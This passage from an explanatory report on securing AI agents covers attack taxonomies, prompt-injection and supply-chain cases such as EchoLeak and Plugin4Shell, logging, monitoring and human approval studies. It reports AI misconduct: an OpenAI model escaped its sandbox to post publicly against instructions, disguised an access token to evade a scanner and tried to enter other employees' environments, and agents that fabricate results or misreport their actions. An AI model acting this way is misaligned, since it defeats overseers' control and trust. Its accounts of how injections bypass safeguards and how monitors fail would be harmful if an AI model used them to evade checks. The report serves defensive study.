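The audit log records every payment under the agent's name, so it would look the same whether the attacker had tricked the agent into making the payments or stolen its credential and made them directly. The two attacks need different responses, because replacing the credential would lock out a thief, but an agent acting as a confused deputy would receive the new one and carry on.

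The same scenario could also illustrate the agencies' other classes. Reviewing permissions only once is a failure of design and configuration, like the customer support agent's outdated permission check. The other agents' unquestioning trust is a structural weakness, and the misleading log is a problem of accountability. The classes are best used as five questions to ask about one system, because sorting its faults into separate categories would hide how they are connected.

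Behaviour risks range from manipulation by an attacker to agents pursuing a goal in an unintended way, such as by disabling security updates. The agencies' structural scenario begins with a small flaw in the software that coordinates several agents. The agents keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious outside tool, supplied by an attacker, that feeds harmful instructions back into the group. The local fault spreads through the system because the agents trust one another.

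To illustrate the problem of accountability, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe several agents that jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. One agent planned the payment, another retrieved the information and a third carried it out, each within a narrow role. Because the logs are scattered across the agents, investigators struggle to identify which agent or design choice caused the error.

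All of these cases are hypothetical, and the guidance contains no figures on how often such failures happen. The agencies still tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. That would rule out an agent that approves payments and edits contracts. The agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security programmes, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats.

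### OWASP's list and MITRE's catalogue

The agencies recommend two public references for working out how someone might attack an agent. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out ten classes of risk. They correspond roughly to the points that the payment passed through:

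| Point | OWASP class |
|---|---|
| Material the model reads | Agent Goal Hijack |
| The model's decision | Rogue Agents |
| Stored memory | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| The tool | Tool Misuse; Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; Unexpected Code Execution |
| The credential | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Other agents | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; Cascading Failures |
| The person who approves | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
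| The log | No class of its own |

OWASP lists the risk that an agent's polished explanation will persuade a person to approve something harmful, and the agencies have no class for this. The agencies do have a class for accountability, whereas none of OWASP's ten risks is about missing or misleading logs. A team that used only the OWASP list could secure the payment agent reasonably well and still be unable to reconstruct a fraud.

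The list comes from expert judgement, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks "are not theoretical", but they name a specific case for only six of the ten classes. They name none for communication between agents, cascading failures, privilege abuse or misplaced human trust. Researchers demonstrated one of the six cases, EchoLeak, but it has no known victims.

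ATLAS classifies what attackers do. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyber attacks. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. In November 2025 ATLAS had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies.

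ATLAS represents the procurement attack as a sequence of steps, while OWASP's categories identify it as a supply chain vulnerability, a privilege abuse and probably a tool misuse, without showing the order. The order is useful to defenders because different attacks may share a step. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. Defending against one of these techniques can stop several attacks.

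ATLAS also grades the evidence for its techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter techniques by maturity. It also describes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases, so a review based on last year's edition would miss a lot.

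ATLAS covers adversaries, so it leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as the agent that disables security updates and the flaw that sets agents replanning endlessly. OWASP covers both, under rogue agents and cascading failures. Neither reference identifies the weaknesses in a particular organisation's systems. To find those, the organisation needs its map of credentials and tools, and someone to work out what each entry would let an attacker do.

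### EchoLeak, OpenCode and Plugin4Shell

The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can read. Copilot could draw an outsider's email into the same context as confidential documents. Reddy and Gujral explain that instructions hidden in such an email could make Copilot include confidential details in a reference to outside content. The employee's software then fetched that content automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email in, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

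The attack got past three safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved web destinations. The last of these failed because a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch content from elsewhere. Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found the vulnerability in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. (CVE is the public register of known vulnerabilities.)

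Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a strong word for a controlled demonstration, since Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. The severity is also debatable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

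The vulnerability in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, was in how it connected to remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that on Windows, OpenCode accepted a web address from a tool server during login without checking it. OpenCode then passed the address to the system's command program, which could run part of it as a command. A malicious server could therefore run any code on a developer's machine.

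The security company Pillar Security reported this in late August 2026, and Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, released a fix on 28 September. Pillar says checking the format of the address was not enough, because a valid-looking address can contain a harmful part. The decisive change was an updated component that marks the whole address as data before passing it on. This is the same remedy as for SQL injection, and it works here too because a command program can keep instructions and data apart when the programmer uses it properly.

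The third case affected four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Developers extend these agents with plugins and can "pin" a plugin to a version that someone has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but did not verify that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's source could substitute other code and gain the same access to a company's systems as the employee running the agent. In Claude Code and Codex, automatic updates could deliver the substitute to people who had installed the plugin long before. The attack depends on where the code is stored, and GitHub's hosting blocks one version of it.

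Researchers at AIR found this vulnerability in May 2026 and named it Plugin4Shell. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed it. Microsoft had not fixed it by mid-September, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it, which leaves existing installations exposed. OWASP had named a class of supply chain vulnerabilities, with an example from a GitHub connector, five months before AIR's discovery, although AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem.

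Makers sometimes dispute whether a reported weakness is their responsibility. Anomaly told Pillar that malicious tool servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Anomaly released its fix without a CVE number or a security notice, so scanning software that relies on those will not flag old versions as vulnerable.

A similar dispute followed when Forever Security found weaknesses in the browsers built into five coding products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that in three of them, a developer who opened a malicious project and clicked one link could lose access keys stored elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their products ask users whether they trust a project before working on it. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that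 everyone clicks "Trust", since the tools are useless otherwise. Anthropic nevertheless accepted a report from Noma Security filed a day after Forever's. The trust prompt is a weak security boundary if people can't work without accepting it.

### Are weaknesses in the model or in ordinary software exploited more?

A useful test is whether the attack would still work if a conventional program replaced the model. Plugin4Shell would, because any program that fails to verify an update has the same fault, and so would the OpenCode attack. EchoLeak would not, because it depended on Copilot following instructions in an email.

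*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its dataset contains 41 vulnerabilities in which a model's action forms part of the attack and 75 in related software where it does not. The researchers collected these cases to test automatic repair, so the proportion doesn't indicate how common each kind is.

Reported flaws generally look conventional. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found 99 types of weakness in 295 GitHub security notices about software for language models. The largest group was long-familiar injection flaws, in which a program treats data as a command, and the paper found no implementation weakness unique to language models. But *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), a Help Net Security article about an OWASP report, describes prompt injection as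 common to most of the cases it covers and relevant to six of OWASP's ten classes.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different parts of an attack. Attackers often gain access through prompt injection, while the notices record the programming error that allowed the damage. CVE-2025-54135, a vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor, involved both. According to SecurityWeek, Cursor let its agent create a sensitive configuration file without the user's approval, so an attacker could use an injected instruction to run code on the user's computer. A security notice could record this as a missing approval, and OWASP could classify it as goal hijack.

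Models can also reintroduce old software flaws. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists one case in which SQL written by a model allowed SQL injection, and another in which a web application displayed a model's output without sanitizing it, so a hidden script could run. In such cases, developers can completely fix the conventional flaw even though the model can still be manipulated. Requiring approval for the configuration file would have blocked that route in Cursor, provided the user read the request.

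Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, which is 4.42 per cent of that year's total and 34.6 per cent more than in 2024. The rise partly reflects how much AI software now exists and how many people are examining it. A CVE records a weakness that somebody found, often a researcher who reported it before any attacker used it, so none of these counts measures exploitation.

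The few signs of real exploitation in these cases point towards ordinary weaknesses. OpenCode confirmed in October 2026 that intruders had breached one of its older systems and exposed access keys that users had stored there. The breach didn't involve manipulating a model. AIR reports that 925 "skills", add-ons for agents, had been taken over from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents, although a takeover doesn't prove that anyone used the skill to do harm. EchoLeak, by contrast, had no known victims.

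This is thin evidence that attackers prefer ordinary software faults, partly because successful prompt injection is hard to detect. In a 2025 demonstration called Shadowleak, a hidden instruction in an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to send data from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. OpenAI has since fixed the problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and device records might contain no trace of it. A company that lost data this way could have searched all its own logs and reported in good faith that nothing had happened.

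## What should be recorded, and how are warning signs found?

Investigators can reconstruct an agent's action only if the system recorded the details at the time. In the supplier fraud described earlier, for example, the log did not include the email that led the agent to pay.

### A useful record of one action

The best place to write the record is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, because every request passes through it. For the fraudulent payment, a full record might look like this:

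| Detail | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | An accounts clerk, through the invoice queue | Ask the clerk what they wanted |
| Model and instruction version | Exact model version; instructions as of 3 March | Find other runs with the same set-up |
| What the model read | Supplier's email, contract, saved note | Find the planted instruction and any other agent that read it |
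| Tool and arguments | Payment program; payee, account number, £18,400 | Establish exactly what the model requested |
| Credential | The payment agent's account and its limits that day | Decide what to revoke |
| Approval | None, or a named person and the text they saw | Separate real approval from auto-approval |
| What changed | Bank reference and new balance | Reverse the payment, if there is still time |

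Some of these details are easy to record badly. Developers often change an agent's written instructions without changing the model, so if the log identifies only the model, reviewers may not be able to tell why the agent started accepting a new kind of invoice. The approval entry should include the text the approver saw, because the agent may have described a new bank account as a routine update. The last entry should come from the payment program or the bank, since an agent may report a payment as complete when the bank has rejected it.

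Logs should also include failed requests. If a file server denies an agent's request for a payroll file, no harm has been done, but the denial may be the earliest sign of a planted instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges, and monitoring its internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

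A company that buys agents from three suppliers may get three log formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, is working on common field names for generative AI. As of April 2026, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had fields for an agent's identifier and version, the model and the conversation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covered document searches and tool calls, including the tool's name, the arguments the model sent and the result.

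Standard recording does not capture all of this by default. Tool arguments, tool results, the model's instructions and the messages it read are all optional, and OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software to leave out the instructions and messages unless the user asks for them. With the default settings, the record of the fraud would contain the name of the payment tool and the time of the call, but not the payee, the amount or the email. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this content is sensitive and often large, that regulations may restrict its storage, and that an organisation may want different people to have access to operational data and users' data.

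Whatever the settings, the conventions for agents and tool calls also had no dedicated fields for the credential, the approver or the state of a record before and after a change. A company would have to add its own fields or take these details from its identity and payment systems.

The field names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked as in development and had no official release. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing recording software not to change the version of the conventions they use by default, so two products that follow the conventions may name the same detail differently. An organisation that builds alerts on these fields should expect to rewrite some of those alerts.

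### Following a task through sub-agents

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. Each span has its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it, and all the spans from one task share a trace identifier. Suppose the procurement agent starts a sub-agent to check a contract, and the sub-agent calls a search tool. An investigator can follow the identifiers from the search back to the procurement agent and then to the clerk's request.

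Investigators can't follow the identifiers from one record to the next if a program fails to pass them on. An outside tool may start work under a new identifier or write no record at all. Investigators can sometimes match records with different identifiers by time and account, but not if sub-agents share an account. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining these records, requires a shared conversation identifier on every span in a conversation and advises customers to give each agent a unique name. OpenTelemetry asks recording software to supply the conversation identifier only when readily available, so developers who manage conversation histories in their own programs may have to add it.

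Stored memory can also leave a gap in the record. If an agent saves a fraudster's bank details from an email in March and uses them in April, the April trace may include the saved note but not the email. A developer can keep the email traceable by storing each note with the identifier of the trace that produced it. Without that identifier, an investigator would have to search everything the agent had read since it began keeping notes.

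Many companies keep only a sample of their traces, because engineers studying speed and reliability mostly need averages. A company that keeps one trace in 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of holding the trace of any particular fraud. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a separate step that saves the content of a model's inputs and outputs, and recommend running it even for traces outside the sample. A company could save everything from agents that move money and only a sample from agents that draft documents.

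### Protected storage and privacy

An attacker who steals an administrator's credential may be able to alter the logs even if agents have no access to them. One common defence is to send each entry immediately to a separate storage service that accepts new entries but blocks changes to existing ones until a set date. Another is to include in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the organisation also needs to copy the latest one regularly to a system the attacker cannot reach. Neither defence helps if an entry was false when the software wrote it.

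Saving the full context at every step of a long session takes a lot of storage, because each step's input repeats the earlier context. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, this means storing about 20 million tokens. Saving only the additions reduces that to 200,000 and loses nothing, provided the software can reassemble them in order.

A full record also duplicates the company's confidential material, including customers' messages and any passwords a tool returned. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer could then see that a payment took four seconds, but only an investigator could open a supplier's email. OpenTelemetry had not yet documented a common way to write these references.

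The company might delete the content after 90 days and keep the rest for longer. That protects people's privacy, but an investigator who discovered the March fraud in August would find a reference to an email that had already been deleted from the log. The retention period should therefore depend partly on how long the company usually takes to discover incidents, within legal limits.

Aggregated analysis reduces how much people have to read. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without private details, then groups similar ones under a short description. Analysts examine the groups rather than the conversations, which can help them notice many accounts making near-identical requests that seem harmless individually. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, so it is a poor way to find a one-off case, such as a single fraudulent payment.

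### Four ways to find warning signs

The simplest way to catch the £18,400 payment is a fixed rule, such as holding any payment over £10,000 to an account added in the past week. A conventional program can apply the rule before the money leaves, at almost no cost, and staff can see exactly why it held the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

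Rules catch only what their writers anticipated, and two payments of £9,200 would get past this rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research in which a scanner blocked a model's command because it contained an access token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

A behavioural baseline can help detect fraud without a rule for each kind. Software learns from past records that the payment agent usually makes about 40 payments a day, in office hours, to familiar suppliers, and raises an alert when activity differs enough from that pattern. The £18,400 payment would probably trigger an alert, but so would the first invoice from a real new supplier, the month-end rush and the agent's behaviour after a model update. A new agent has no history to compare with, and if an attacker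 was already active while the software was learning, the software will treat the fraud as normal. The agencies warn that these tools are also ineffective against an attacker who uses a genuine agent's identity, until something clearly abnormal happens.

A second model can read the record alongside the original request and assess whether the actions make sense. It might catch the instruction in the supplier's email to skip the contract check, which an alert based on amounts and times would miss. It can also detect a familiar trick that has been reworded. But it costs more to run than a rule, and it also reads the fraudster's email, so a prompt injection aimed at the agent may work on the monitor too. Using a different model from the agent's makes both less likely to fail in the same way. If the monitor rereads the whole session after each step, its costs grow as storage costs do, about a hundredfold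 over 200 steps. Running it less often saves money but delays detection.

The remaining method compares what an agent reports with logs that the agent did not write. If the agent reports 41 payments and the bank lists 42, staff know something is wrong without guessing how it happened. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and flagging differences between what an agent states it will do and what it does. Exact comparisons like the payment count should produce few false alerts once staff allow for delays, such as a payment that reaches the bank's records a day late.

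This method would miss the £18,400 payment if the agent accurately reported paying the new account. It would, however, catch a thief who used the agent's stolen credential to make a payment directly. The second model might never be given that payment to check, because no model was involved. The method also depends on an independent log, which the customer in the Shadowleak demonstration may not have had.

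Companies usually apply rules and baselines first, because these take little enough compute to run on every action. The second model can then examine the actions they flag. With this arrangement the model doesn't receive the cases that the earlier checks missed, so it is worth also giving it complete sessions from the agents that can do the most damage.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful actions (10 × 0.95) and about 5,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.005). Only 0.19 per cent of these roughly 5,010 alerts are correct. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

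False alerts outnumber true ones because harmful actions are so rare. There are about 100,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alerts. Raising the catch rate to 100 per cent would add only half a true alert a day. For half of all alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, or one harmless action in 100,000. Buyers therefore can't estimate the workload from a supplier's advertised 95 per cent catch rate unless the supplier also gives the false positive rate.

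A second, slower check can examine the 5,010 alerts before a person does. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Daily review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% | About 33,000 hours |
| After the first check | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% | 167 hours |
| After the second check | 8.6 | 100 | 8% | 3.6 hours |

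One person could review the remaining 109 alerts in half a working day, although 92 per cent would still be false. However, the company now misses about 1.5 harmful actions a day, or about 44 in a 30-day month, rather than 0.5 a day. These figures hold only if the second check can tell apart cases that the first could not. If both checks use the same model to read the same text, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

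The company can also reduce false alerts by monitoring fewer actions. If only 100,000 of the million actions change anything, and all 10 harmful ones are among them, the first check produces about 500 false alerts rather than 5,000. But an agent can leak confidential data through a web request that appears only to read a page, so the company needs to be careful about which actions it leaves out.

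False alerts also build up over a long session. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one alert at this false positive rate. A monitor that paused the agent at every alert would interrupt most sessions of this length for no reason. Assessing the session as a whole avoids this, but alerts may then come later, after the agent has done more of the work.

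Staff cannot tell from the alerts how many harmful actions the monitor misses. About 995,000 actions pass without an alert each day, and on average only one harmful action is among them every two days, so checking 1,000 at random would almost never find one. Staff can instead run harmless test actions that imitate harmful ones and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 95 out of 100, the true catch rate for that kind of action is probably between about 89 and 98 per cent. The tests may not cover what a real attacker does.

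### How AI developers monitor their own agents

OpenAI built its current monitor after problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which was in limited internal use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries.

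OpenAI found that existing checks looked only at individual actions, so each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a security boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue after a false alarm.

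OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. The post does not give the number of tasks, the catch rate, the false positive rate, the time between an action and an alert, or the share of OpenAI's internal agent sessions that the monitor covers. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, so part of the improvement could be due to chance.

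The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before taking effect. In another case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. Both actions would have been more serious if they had worked, and an organisation deciding how much to trust a monitor should consider what the agent attempted as well as what it achieved.

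OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company could only count the cases it noticed. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less. This can easily reduce the catch rate, and outsiders can't tell whether it did without published figures.

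In August, OpenAI announced work to strengthen monitoring through all stages of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a system that combines automated investigators with activation classifiers, programs that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process.

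That rule requires justification for continuing rather than for stopping, which is sensible for models that might do serious harm. It is practical only if there are few alerts. The invented company's first check would produce about 209 alerts an hour, enough to keep seven reviewers busy day and night, while the two checks together would produce fewer than five an hour. An agent could keep working for up to half an hour after an alert unless the system also suspends the process while staff investigate.

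OpenAI uses a similar layered design to protect against customers who misuse its models for cyber attacks. It trains the models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on live use and searches for abuse afterwards. The later search cannot prevent the first harmful act, but it can use slower methods and cover many sessions.

Anthropic's August figures, mentioned earlier, suggest very wide coverage with little human review. If all the cases its review system passed to people came from the billion or so decisions it analysed, people saw roughly one decision in 4.5 million. This could mean that the agents rarely did anything worrying or that the automated review discarded too much. Only a measured catch rate would show which.

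### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A monitor that reads this text may find a harmful plan before the model acts on it. When OpenAI's model disguised the access token, it wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get past the scanner. A reviewer who saw only the commands would have had to infer that purpose.

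A statement like that is a good reason to stop a session, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the session is safe. A model may act on information it never mentions, and its written explanation may not match the computation that produced the action. Developers can also accidentally suppress these warnings. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning contains a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

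Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Customers may see less of the reasoning than the developer does, because some providers supply only a summary. Recording the reasoning also makes the logs larger and may repeat personal details from whatever the model has read.

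An organisation can find out how much its monitor depends on a model's written reasoning by running the same test cases with and without it. If the catch rate falls from 95 to 60 per cent without the reasoning, the monitor misses eight times as many harmful actions. The organisation should run this test before it switches to a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

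## How well can people supervise AI actions?

Automatic checks reduce the number of actions that need attention, but a person still has to decide on the rest, and on any request that an agent can't carry out without approval. How much protection this gives depends on how often people decide correctly, which researchers have only recently begun to measure for agents.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose an accounts clerk has to approve the fraudulent £18,400 payment before the agent can make it. The clerk can prevent the fraud only if the payment program holds the money until they answer. They also need to see the supplier's email, the contract and the account the company paid last time. They need time to compare these, and enough experience to know that a change of bank details by email is a common sign of fraud. Finally, they need a reason to refuse, and a manager who counts cleared requests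 and complains about late payments gives them a reason to approve instead.

Gaube and colleagues describe similar conditions in general terms. To monitor a system, people must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness. The intervention must also be practical, and it may not be if it takes too much effort or people have to repeat it too often. The framework draws on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024) on the two basic requirements mentioned earlier, understanding and control.

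Citing Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Incentives can have a similar effect, such as when productivity targets reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

### Automation bias

People who supervise automation tend to accept its recommendations instead of looking for independent evidence, which is known as automation bias. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails.

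Reliable systems are harder to supervise in one respect. If an agent makes one bad request in 1,000 and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer sees a bad one about once every four working weeks, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. Explanations don't always solve this problem. Gaube and colleagues cite a study by Cecil and colleagues (2024) in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task.

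The broadest evidence from before agents came into wide use is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as worse than "either alone", which is a stronger claim. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a person 70 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent, the combination is worse than the model alone, because the person overrules some correct answers, but much better than the person alone. The meta-analysis therefore shows that adding a person to an AI system may not improve its decisions, but not that human review is useless.

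### Can people spot an agent's mistakes?

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the rest an error that the tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

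Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. After 79 per cent of their misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an organisation can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

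Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowledge of payments is more important than knowledge of agents for someone reviewing payments.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came right after one with failing tests, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and some errors were much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

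Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. Participants could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 still ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

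Neither study tested security decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

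People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46 per cent of them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them.

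Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling. A traveller might welcome the phone call without having asked for it. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model-review group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment involved no attacker and no real accounts.

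Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of a security decision. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request would not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among people who had answered 50 or more requests.

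That decline is good evidence of fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Testers also weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces manual approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

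| Study | Participants | What they judged | Security decision? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Whether code was correct | No | Fixed 39% of silent errors |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | 12 technology employees | Whether a web agent had done its task | No | 16 of 31 attempts ended wrong |
| Yan | 113 people outside software | Whether to permit unrequested actions | Partly, with no attacker | Blocked 60% when approving every action |
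| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Whether to permit a dangerous command | Yes | Refused 13.6% |

The last two results may differ partly because problems were more common in Yan's experiment, where more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones, and real approval queues are probably more like that.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

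Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of the permission requests in Claude Code. A later Anthropic article puts the figure at 97 per cent. The company links the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them.

An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful. Suppose 1,000 requests include five dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five and approves 99.5 per cent, while a reviewer who approves everything has a rate of 100 per cent. A third reviewer refuses 70 harmless requests out of personal preference and approves all five dangerous ones. This reviewer has the lowest approval rate, 93 per cent, but has stopped nothing harmful. An organisation has to know how many of the harmful requests reviewers refuse to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

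Anthropic also notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read some of what they approve. The lower rate is weaker evidence that they neglect the rest, because a plan for a whole task contains more to disagree with than a request to run one routine command.

Approval rates also leave out actions that nobody reviewed. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows almost any command. As noted earlier, experienced users are more likely to turn on full auto-approval. People who use these settings review very few actions, so the quality of their review makes little difference.

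### Automatic approval in Claude Code

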